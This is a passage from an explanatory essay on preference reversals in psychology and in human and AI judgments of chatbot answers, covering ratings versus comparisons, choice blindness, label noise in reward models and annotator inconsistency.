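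Suppose Ruth fills in 1.5 million. Her answer implies that preventing ten deaths is worth exactly an extra 500 million kronor, so the two treatments are equally good at that price. A large group of people like her should then split about evenly between them, but 90% of the Swedish public chose the safe treatment. In a second scenario, about slipped discs and a risk of paralysis, 94% did. Specialists in setting health-care priorities, whom Persson and colleagues recruited through an international society, were only slightly more consistent, with 81% and 86% choosing the safe treatment.

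These percentages show how many people favour safety, but not how strongly. Someone who is exactly indifferent needs only a slight reason to choose one treatment over the other, so many might have chosen the cheaper treatment if the safer one had cost slightly more. Persson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people switched.

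They also excluded everyone who gave the safe treatment a cost no higher than that of the risky one, which left 660 of 1,217 people in the cancer scenario. Most of the people excluded were probably protesting against putting a price on lives. That is a large exclusion, although people protesting for that reason would have been unlikely to choose the treatment that kills 1% of patients.

The 1 million kronor shown on the screen could also have led people to write figures that were too low, so that the safe treatment was worth more to them than the price they had written. Persson and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Slovic ruled out biased matching as the cause in 1975 and many of their specialists have experience with both tasks.

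### Why choosing favours the most important attribute

People who choose name an option and try to tell the options apart, whereas people who match give a number and try to make the options equal. Choosers may also want a reason they can defend, a need that Persson and colleagues stress, and "nobody dies" is easier to defend than a sum in kronor. Other psychologists explain the difference between choosing and matching in other ways, and they have tested their explanations by adding tasks that share some features of each.

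Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared five tasks using pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People were more likely to favour the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose between the options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched the options or gave each a value in money. Results for the rating task fell in between.

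Fischer and Hawkins explain this by *strategy compatibility*. A question with a qualitative answer, such as "which one?", encourages people to reason qualitatively, for example by taking the option that is best on what matters most. A question with a quantitative answer encourages them to trade amounts against each other. For options without risk, they found that this effect was much stronger than scale compatibility. That finding matters for text because a written answer shares no unit with anything.

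Ratings of how strongly someone prefers one option to another don't fit this explanation easily, because people answer with a degree. *Goal-based construction of preferences* (Fischer, Carmon and colleagues, 1999) proposes that the most important attribute gains weight when the goal is to differentiate between options and loses weight when the goal is to equate them. The ratings fit this proposal more easily, because someone who rates the strength of her preference is still differentiating between the options.

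Choice-based matching separates the goal of a task from the form of the response. An analyst asks Ruth whether she prefers X at $30 million or Y. If she says X, the analyst raises X's cost, and if she says Y, the analyst lowers it, until she can't decide. Each response is a choice, but the goal is to find the cost at which she values the options equally. Lives should weigh as heavily here as in any other choice if the form of the response is what matters, and less if the goal is. Fischer and colleagues included this method among their tasks and report that their three studies strongly supported the goal explanation over its competitors.

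Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, defend another explanation, *structure compatibility*. In matching, people see a trade-off between two attributes and respond with another trade-off between them. In choosing, they see the same trade-off but respond only with the name of an option, and this loss of detail favours the most important attribute. A rating is also a single value, so ratings should follow the same pattern as choices, even though people rate each option alone.

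Selart and colleagues asked 32 students to imagine needing medical treatment. Each treatment had scores from 0 to 100 for effectiveness and pain relief. In the matching task, a student might see that treatment A scores 35 for pain relief and 30 for effectiveness, while treatment B scores 30 for pain relief and has a blank for effectiveness. If she writes 32 to make the two equally attractive, 2 points of effectiveness make up for 5 points of pain relief, so effectiveness has 2.5 times the weight. The students also rated single treatments from 0 to 100, and the researchers used those ratings to work out how much each attribute counted.

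Among students who evaluated treatments with guaranteed outcomes, effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief in matching and 4.25 times in ratings. When the treatments worked in only 25% of cases, the ratios were 1.52 in matching and 2.32 in ratings. So ratings showed a prominence effect too, although the samples were tiny. The calculation also left out five students whose ratings gave pain relief no positive weight.

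The matching answers also depended on which number was blank. When the blank was in the treatment with more pain relief, students gave effectiveness 3.47 times the weight of pain relief if they filled in effectiveness, but 1.86 times if they filled in pain relief. When the blank was in the other treatment, the difference was much smaller (1.49 against 1.35).

In a second experiment, with another 32 students, Selart and colleagues replaced one of the attributes with the probability that the treatment works. Probability was the more important attribute in matching, and it got even more weight in both choices and ratings. This helps to explain the gambling results. Scale compatibility explains why people set high prices on bets with big prizes, but not why they give so much weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The prominence effect can explain that weight if the chance of winning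 is the most important attribute of a bet.

These explanations are hard to separate using only choices and matches. Their predictions differ more clearly when people rate one option at a time, because raters give a number but don't have to make two options equally attractive. Fischer and Hawkins found that ratings fell between choices and matches, while Selart and colleagues found that ratings were well away from matches.

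### Applying somebody else's values

Everyone in these experiments used their own values, but a contractor who labels data for an AI company often has to apply the company's instructions. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, studied people in a similar position to the contractor's.

Huber and colleagues asked 80 business students to evaluate ski trips for an imaginary travel company. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each level of five attributes, such as cost, the quality of the slopes and the chance of good snow. After practising, the students made 18 choices among three trips, rated 18 single trips from 1 to 9, and completed 18 matches, each time by filling in the level of the most important attribute. They earned more money the closer their answers came to the company's values. Because the researchers had set those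 values, they could measure each method's error against them, which is impossible when people express their own preferences.

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weight of the most important attribute | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Extra weight on the step from the worst level to the middle one | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Seconds per judgment | 19 | 11 | 26 |

The prominence effect had disappeared from choice. If anything, choosers gave the most important attribute too little weight, but the shortfall could have been due to chance. Matching produced a large error, which Huber and colleagues attributed to scale compatibility. A second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, found the same pattern, with matching off by 23%.

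The effect may arise while people work out or defend their own trade-offs, and go away when they are given the trade-offs. Huber and colleagues suggest instead that seeing all five bars may have made it seem unreasonable to concentrate on one attribute. Their students did weigh the top three attributes more evenly than they should have. Written guidelines for labellers are rarely as exact as a bar chart, so labellers probably fall between these students and people free to follow their own taste.

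Choices had a different flaw, in that students penalized bad features more than they rewarded good ones. The company valued a rise in the chance of good snow from 50% to 70% exactly as much as a rise from 70% to 90%, so the first rise should have made up half the value of going from 50% to 90%. In the students' choices, it made up about 70%. Ratings had a milder version of the same bias, and matching had hardly any.

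### Seeing the options together or alone

Preferences can also reverse when everyone gives the same kind of answer, if one group sees the options together and another sees them separately. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine that they were music students buying a second-hand music dictionary, and to say how much they would pay. Some people saw two dictionaries (*joint evaluation*), and others saw only one of them (*separate evaluation*).

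| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average offer, seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Average offer, seen alone | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so people who saw only one dictionary had little basis for judging the number, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. People who saw both dictionaries could compare 20,000 entries with 10,000, which made the torn cover seem trivial.

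Hsee's explanation predicts that seeing a second option has a large effect only where an attribute means little by itself. A $16 prize and a one-in-three chance are both easy to understand without a second bet, so the explanation is consistent with Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel's finding that seeing the other bet didn't reduce reversals.

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, make a similar distinction for consumer goods. People who compare products directly give more weight to attributes they can compare easily and precisely, such as price, while people who evaluate each product separately give more weight to attributes that are harder to compare but mean more by themselves, such as brand name.

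In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, Chang and colleagues (2024, *Does counting change what counts*) found that people making decisions about hiring, donations and policy tend to favour the option that is better on the attribute described in numbers. The researchers attribute this to a feeling that numbers are easier to use in comparisons. People who are more comfortable with numbers are more likely to show the bias.

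Joint evaluation gives people more information, and for the dictionary it seems more trustworthy, since anyone who uses the dictionary will care about the missing entries long after forgetting the cover. But a comparison can also draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice in use. Labellers who compare two answers are not in the same position as people using the product, since the tenant who wants the deposit back will normally read only one.

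### Building an option instead of picking one

Product customisation is closer to what Ruth did on Monday than naming a price or filling in a blank, because the customer produces an option. *Contingent response to self-customization procedures* (Valenzuela, Dhar and Zettelmeyer, 2009) compared people who set each feature of a product in turn, as on the computer maker Dell's website, with people who picked from a list of complete products.

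In the first study, 86 students had to buy travel insurance for a semester in Australia. The policy had three features with three levels each, which made 27 possible policies. For example, the deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) was $500 in the basic policy, $250 for an extra $25, or $100 for an extra $40. One group built a policy feature by feature and the other picked one from all 27, so both groups could choose the same policies at the same prices. Everyone then saw the policy they had chosen and could change it.

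Valenzuela and colleagues called a policy a compromise if at least two of its three features were at the middle level. Seven of the 27 policies qualify, so people picking at random would choose a compromise 26% of the time. People who built their policy ended up with a compromise 40.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for those who picked a complete policy.

The second study used real purchases. Forty-eight students in Hong Kong received HK$10 and spent some or all of it on a pen they customised. Builders got a compromise 69.2% of the time and pickers 46.2%. With so few people, a difference of that size could be chance (p < .09). Builders also chose middle levels more often across all three features, and that difference was statistically significant.

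Valenzuela and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of trade-off people face. A builder makes several small decisions, each setting one feature against its price, and the middle level is a comfortable choice each time. Someone facing 27 complete policies has to weigh all the features against each other. To avoid this, people may fall back on a simple rule, such as taking whatever is best on the most important feature, which leads to extreme choices. That would be the prominence effect again, with building in place of matching. Builders also found the task easier, were more satisfied with the result and were more willing to buy it.

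The builders' task was only partly like writing. They selected from menus that showed them where the middle was, and adding a feature took no skill or effort. The pickers' task was also not quite the same as Ruth's on Thursday, since they had 27 options and she had two answers.

### What these explanations predict for written answers

None of these experiments asked participants to write even a paragraph, so none tested the predictions below. The predictions come from extending each explanation to text, and some go further beyond the evidence than others.

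Hsee's explanation applies most directly to Ruth's case. She can tell that an answer is rude or gets the law wrong without seeing another answer. It is harder to tell whether four sentences are too few, because that depends on what else the answer could have contained. Length, the number of steps and the presence of a sample letter are hard to judge alone, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionary experiment. They should therefore count for more when she compares answers than when she writes one, and her apparent change of mind between Monday and Thursday went in that direction. Her ratings of single answers should then agree more with her demonstrations than with her comparisons, because she rates each answer without another beside it.

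The prominence effect leads to a different prediction. When Ruth compares two answers, her goal is to tell them apart, so the quality she considers most important should gain weight. If that quality is accuracy, her comparisons would be stricter about accuracy than her own writing. If it is thoroughness, they would favour longer answers. But the experiments compared choice with matching, and a person writing an answer isn't trying to make it equal to anything, so the prediction also assumes that writers balance qualities against each other roughly as matchers do. Of the evidence here, only the customisation studies support that assumption, and only a little. Under structure compatibility, ratings should agree with comparisons, which is the opposite of what Hsee's explanation implies.

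A developer could test these two explanations without any ratings by giving two groups of labellers the same prompts and answers but changing which quality the guidelines put first. If prominence causes the gap between demonstrations and comparisons, the gap should move to whichever quality is listed first. If the gap comes from attributes that are hard to judge alone, it should stay with length and coverage whatever the guidelines say. If Huber and colleagues' result also holds for text, precise guidelines should shrink or remove the prominence gap.

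The experiments lead to conflicting predictions about whether people comparing answers will prefer extreme ones. If writing an answer resembles building a policy feature by feature, writers should settle on moderate length, caveats and formality, while people who pick between complete answers should go for extremes. But when the students in Huber and colleagues' study chose between options, they penalised the worst level of each attribute, which should favour answers that are decent in every respect over brilliant ones with one glaring fault. Their task looks closer to data labelling, because they saw three options at a time and applied somebody else's values. A bias against visible faults is therefore slightly more likely in comparisons than a preference for extremes.

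The results on numbers suggest that if the labelling screen showed a word count or an automatic accuracy score beside each answer, labellers would start to favour the answer that did better on it, even when their instructions didn't mention it. Someone writing a demonstration on an empty page sees no such number, so this small change to the screen could widen the gap between demonstrations and comparisons.

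In any test where people write the answers themselves, effort and skill also affect the results, and the insurance study suggests a way around this. Ruth could set the features of the answer she wants, such as its length, its tone and whether it includes a sample letter, and a language model could write it. On another day, she would pick from finished answers that vary in those same features. Adding the letter would take her no more work than leaving it out, so if her two choices still disagreed, tiredness and poor drafting could not explain it.

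## Experiments with people who judge AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, applied the choosing-and-pricing design to AI answers, using ratings instead of prices. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. Some crowdworkers saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which asked for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and left room for personal judgment. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis pools the verdicts of three.

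If one answer has a pooled rating of 5 and another has 4, the comparisons should favour the first. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of pairs.

| | Comparisons: equal | Comparisons: first answer | Comparisons: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

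Most of that 59% comes from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the 41.5% in which both picked a winner.

The rating scale itself produces some of the ties. Two answers can both deserve a 6 even though one is slightly better, and someone who sees them together will pick the better one. Pooling the ratings may produce more ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, answers averaging 4.7 and 5.3 both became a 5.

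Contradictions in a third of the decided pairs are still a lot, since two unrelated sets of verdicts would contradict each other in half. But carelessness can't be ruled out here as it was in the gambling experiments, where the contradictions ran in one direction, because "first" and "second" are arbitrary labels.

Length didn't count for more in comparisons in this data, despite the previous section's argument that it should. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length either. With answers this short, there wasn't much length to reward, whereas Ruth chose between a few sentences and a full page.

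### Different formats or different people

Thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so nobody's ratings could contradict their own comparisons. The 59% therefore reflects both the effect of the format and ordinary disagreement between people, which was common. On comparisons alone, a fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when either the fourth person or the majority, but not both, said "equal". *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) found similar agreement, 62% to 70%, including when people compared answers to two different prompts.

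The same rule gives the formats in the table above an agreement score of about 63%, because they match on 40.6% of pairs and half-match on 45%. So changing both the format and the people produced no more disagreement than changing the people alone.

That comparison slightly understates the possible effect of the format. A verdict pooled from three people varies less than one person's, so two pooled sets of comparisons should have agreed on more than 62.7% of pairs. The format could account for at most the difference between 63% and that higher figure, which is unknown because no second group of people made the same comparisons.

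Bansal and colleagues ran several checks, but none settles why the formats disagree. Using a different three of the four annotators barely changed the result, so the 59% is stable, but this doesn't explain its cause. The two answers in a pair were closer in quality when the formats contradicted each other, with an average gap of 1.28 rating points, compared with 1.58 when they agreed. Random error would produce that pattern, since close calls are easy to get wrong, but so would a small shift in what people weigh.

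They also had people rate both answers side by side from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. People gave numbers in both cases, so joint and separate evaluation may have led people to rank the answers differently. Or any two pooled sets of verdicts on these answers may differ that often when ties count as disagreement.

When a single AI judge both rates and compares answers, differences between people can't explain any disagreement between the two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a standard OpenAI chat model, rated and compared about 42,000 pairs of answers, and its ratings disagreed with its comparisons on 58% of them. Where it picked a winner both times, it picked opposite winners in 38% of cases.

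People's written explanations suggest what could change between rating and comparing. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with a long list of rules, and both answers broke the rules. Raters gave the first answer a middling 4 and the second a 2, listing the requirements the second had missed. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them wrote that the first was "kind of boring in comparison". A rater can judge an answer only against the instructions, but someone comparing two answers that both ignore the instructions may disregard that shared fault and choose based on their differences. According to the abstract, people rate denser answers higher and prefer accuracy in comparisons, but in this example the second answer was denser, and raters scored it lower while most comparers preferred it.

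### A winner that depends on the test

Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the format affects which training method looks best. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate compared with picking one of the 64 answers at random.

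| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Training on comparisons easily beats training on ratings when people judge the answers by comparing them. When people rate the answers instead, training on ratings leads by 0.7 points, which is too little to call a win.

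The reversal is clearer in a version that used a different type of reward model and had GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The model trained on comparisons led 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge compared answers, but trailed 42.0% to 47.7% when it rated them. The pattern remained after the ratings were turned into pairs and both reward models were trained with the same formula, so the formula isn't the cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned the judge's tendencies in one format and then done well when those same tendencies decided the score.

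InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the model trained only on demonstrations could likewise come partly from being tested in the format it was trained on. Bansal and colleagues' results give reason to suspect this, but they don't show how large the advantage would be for a model trained on human data with a different method.

### The same people in both formats

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) had the same annotators rate and compare answers. For each prompt, an annotator rated two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which one was better and by how much. The preferences correlated strongly with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, which supports the idea that many ties occur because the scale is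 coarse.

A correlation of 0.90 is very different from the results for separate raters and comparers, but the design made consistency easy. Annotators chose right after rating, with both answers in front of them, so they could make the choice match the ratings they had just given. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs on which even those three were far apart. The correlation does suggest that rating answers and picking a winner produce much the same ranking when people see both answers each time. If so, a gap between ratings and comparisons would have to come mainly from seeing the answers separately, unlike the gap between choosing bets and pricing them.

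A longer break between tasks makes it harder for people to copy their earlier answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists rate 150 Chinese paintings, wait two days and then compare paintings in pairs. Each specialist worked on one type of painting, and five specialists judged each item. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers derived each specialist's verdicts from their ratings. One problem with the ratings was that specialists used the scale differently. One specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the very top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists.

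These figures measure how well specialists agreed with each other within a format. They don't show whether one specialist's comparisons contradicted that specialist's own ratings, though readers could check this once Zhao and colleagues release the raw judgments. Zhao and colleagues also misread Bansal and colleagues as having found disagreement between ratings and comparisons from the same annotators.

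Any such test must account for how often people contradict themselves when nothing changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

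*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a different kind of repetition, in which the two answers swap places. On complex tasks, human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs.

People change about a third of their verdicts even when the format stays the same, and ratings and comparisons from different people contradict each other on about a third of the pairs where neither is a tie. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the same-format figures include moves to or from a tie, while the figure for ratings against comparisons excludes ties and pools several people. Still, they make it hard to attribute the contradictions in Bansal and colleagues' table mainly to the format.

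### AI judges and a confident tone

Experimenters have more control over a language model than over a person. The same model can score an answer and compare it with another without remembering one task during the other, and a computer can check some kinds of quality exactly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used four open models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen.

The researchers started with pairs of chatbot answers to general questions and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content the same, including any mistakes. When the judges compared the pair again, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they instead scored each answer from 1 to 7, their ranking reversed in only 9% of cases.

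In a second test, each prompt came with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges were told to assess only whether the answers followed the rules. Both answers followed all three and differed only in tone, so the correct verdict was a tie. When judges scored the answers, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers, they chose "tie" only 2% to 7% of the time, even though it was one of the options. In comparisons, judges also often preferred a confident-sounding answer that broke one or two rules to an answer that broke none, while their scores separated the two about as well as before.

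Scores are too coarse to reflect small differences, such as a change of tone. That explains some of the gap between 9% and 35%, but it can't explain all of it, because the broken rules still showed up in the scores.

This complicates the finding that comparisons bring specialists closer together. People can agree because they have all judged quality well, or because they have all responded to the same conspicuous difference. Tripathi and colleagues could check judgments against a correct answer, and the format with fewer ties did worse by that standard. There is no correct answer about the beauty of a landscape painting, and Ruth's two answers about the deposit fall somewhere between these cases.

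Experiments with AI judges can show that a change of format is enough to change a verdict when the judge, answers and criterion stay the same. They can't show that people's verdicts change too, or for the same reasons. People get tired, remember the previous answer and may want to look consistent. AI judges can be more biased by the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose the second answer about 5 percentage points more often than the first, while the researchers cite a bias of 25% to 75% for AI judges. The four judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments are 2024 models that newer ones have long overtaken, but Feng and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to hold a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

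This caution about people matters little to a developer who trains on AI judgments, because the model will learn to sound assertive if the judge rewards assertiveness.

### Fifty annotators and a hidden swap

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone secretly switches their choice. Psychologists had done this with photographs of faces and called the failure to notice *choice blindness*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed an answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected.

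In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant didn't object. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

It is tempting to conclude that these people had no preference. The justifications suggest otherwise for many of them.

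| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Neither (vague praise) | 35.5% |
| The person noticed the swap | 9.0% |

In about a third of cases, people were looking at the answer they had not chosen and still gave reasons that fitted the one they had. They seem to have remembered the reasons for their choice without checking what was on the page. Some may have noticed the manipulation and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

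To notice a swap, people had to remember which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had picked a moment ago, and the page didn't help, because it showed only one answer, with no label. Someone could miss the swap and still have a preference, which only requires a tendency to pick the same answer again. Ruth, for example, could choose the answer with the sample letter every time and still miss a swap if she was skimming or trusted the website. Finding out whether a preference is stable requires asking for it again, which Wu lists as future work.

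The swap came after participants chose, so their original choices were still recorded accurately, and the 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. The experiment casts doubt on participants' explanations instead. The 21% who defended the swapped answer show that giving a fluent reason for a choice doesn't prove that the reason drove it. This is a problem for datasets that collect written justifications along with preferences.

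In a separate test of how much damage unreliable labels do, Wu randomly reversed the recorded preference in 10% to 50% of the training pairs for several reward models. For a small reward model, the average gap between the rewards of the better and the worse answer fell by half when 16.3% of labels were wrong. For a larger one, it took 32.6%. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks a pair the way the original label does, hardly changed at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

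Wu presents this as damage that standard checks miss. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts some of it. Suppose Ruth picks the long answer 73% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 1. If 16.3% of her recorded choices are reversed at random, she appears to pick it 65.5% of the time, and the gap falls to about 0.64. The long answer still has the higher reward, so accuracy should hold up.

High error rates do cause damage. With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information, and using the resulting reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The scores also tended to rise with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.39, so a reward model trained on noise can look as if it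 has learned that people like long answers.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The people who chose again after three days were least reliable on these close pairs. But Wu's experiment reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas people who waver on close pairs will get about half of them "right".

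### Was there a preference to measure?

A wavering annotator might have a weak preference, a preference that depends on the wording, or none at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out which before deciding how to combine people's answers. They sort responses into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds because the task demands it.
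- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the context.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads the question.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's values or tastes, even if only weakly.

To tell them apart, they propose four tests of consistency. The first three check whether the person gives the same answer at another time, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and when the options appear in another order. The fourth checks whether the person's answers to different questions about the same value fit together.

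They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the first case as a non-attitude. They classify the second as a constructed preference, because the neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Of the 44 cases, they count 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

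These counts cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings express no opinion. The classification also depends on the content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have an opinion about. The finding that all the unstable scores for generic content were non-attitudes is therefore close to true by definition. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores may well have thought the reply was fine each time and not known what number to give it.

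In PluriHarms, the second dataset, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Anyone who knows about reactors would see that the second request is just as dangerous. Someone who doesn't might read it as a question about efficiency, in which case the gap reflects a lack of knowledge more than an unstable view of harm.

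They then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the overall result. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared view, the two halves should have had similar averages.

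How people use the rating scale may explain part of this. Someone who rates every alarming prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Selecting for consistency may therefore select for severity, whether or not the severe raters have better-formed views. Leaving out the same number of people at random would also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% should be compared with that baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

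They are more careful than their title suggests, and accept that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences. They expect the most trouble with harm, political neutrality and other contested values. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit this only loosely. People were more consistent when they had called one answer much better, but even then, about a quarter of the time, they did not favor the same answer three days later.

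Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model, even one with its own error rate for each person and each prompt, could not account for all of these inconsistencies. A person with no opinion and a person whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, and errors that lean towards leniency won't average out. They also argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who passed attention checks. Age, politics and personality hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen such people out in advance.

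A more important gap for merging signals is that they applied their tests only to ratings. A person can pass every test within one format and still be inconsistent between formats, as people were in Loomes and Pogrebna's gambling experiment. If Ruth writes a short answer every Monday and picks a long one every Thursday, she is consistent over time in both tasks. A developer using these tests would conclude that she genuinely prefers short answers and also that she genuinely prefers long ones.

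### Judging without writing

None of these teams collected demonstrations. Their participants judged answers that a model had already written, so the closest thing to Ruth's Monday task is rating one answer at a time. The resemblance is limited because a writer has to think of what to include, while a rater responds to what is already on the page. If Ruth gives a four-sentence answer a 6, we can't tell from her rating whether she would have thought of adding a sample letter or bothered to write one.

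If the same people did every task at least twice, the repetitions would show how often they agree with themselves, a baseline that the experiment with separate raters and comparers lacked. Suppose people pick the same winner 70% of the time when they repeat a comparison, and their repeated ratings also imply the same winner 70% of the time. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, ratings and comparisons would agree roughly 70% of the time. Agreement of only 55% would suggest that the format affects people's judgments.

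Demonstrations are harder to fit into this scheme because nobody writes the same answer twice. The experimenters would have to decide beforehand which features to compare, such as length or whether the answer includes a sample letter, and check how often those features recur when Ruth writes a new answer to the same prompt.

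## What happens when demonstrations are set against pairwise judgments

Driving avoids this difficulty, because a computer can measure how someone drives and later replay the drive with that person as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, did this with 15 students. In the first session, the students drove a simulated car along a 9.6-mile track, with instructions to drive as they would on real roads. In the second, they rode while the car drove itself through four stretches of road, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

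The students did not know that one of the four styles was their own. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles to hide this, because people in a pilot had recognised their own clumsy braking. After experiencing all four styles on a stretch of road, the students scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. These scores are ratings rather than pairwise judgments, but the students had all four styles to compare when they gave them.

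Basu and colleagues scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at a junction. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one stretch. The difference was significant on only two stretches. On another, the students preferred a less defensive style than their own, because several had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car.

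The test treats each stretch as a separate observation, so 15 people produce about 60 observations. Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, though. On the stop-light stretch, one of the two with a significant difference, students who picked favourites at random would, on average, have seemed to want more aggressive driving than their own. The aggressive car scored −1.82 there and the defensive car 0.77, on a scale where the average student is near 0.

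The students mostly thought they were choosing their own style. On each stretch, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they considered most like their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. One student complained that a replay of their own driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The students may also have assumed that the ride they liked best was theirs, since they answered both questions in the same interview.

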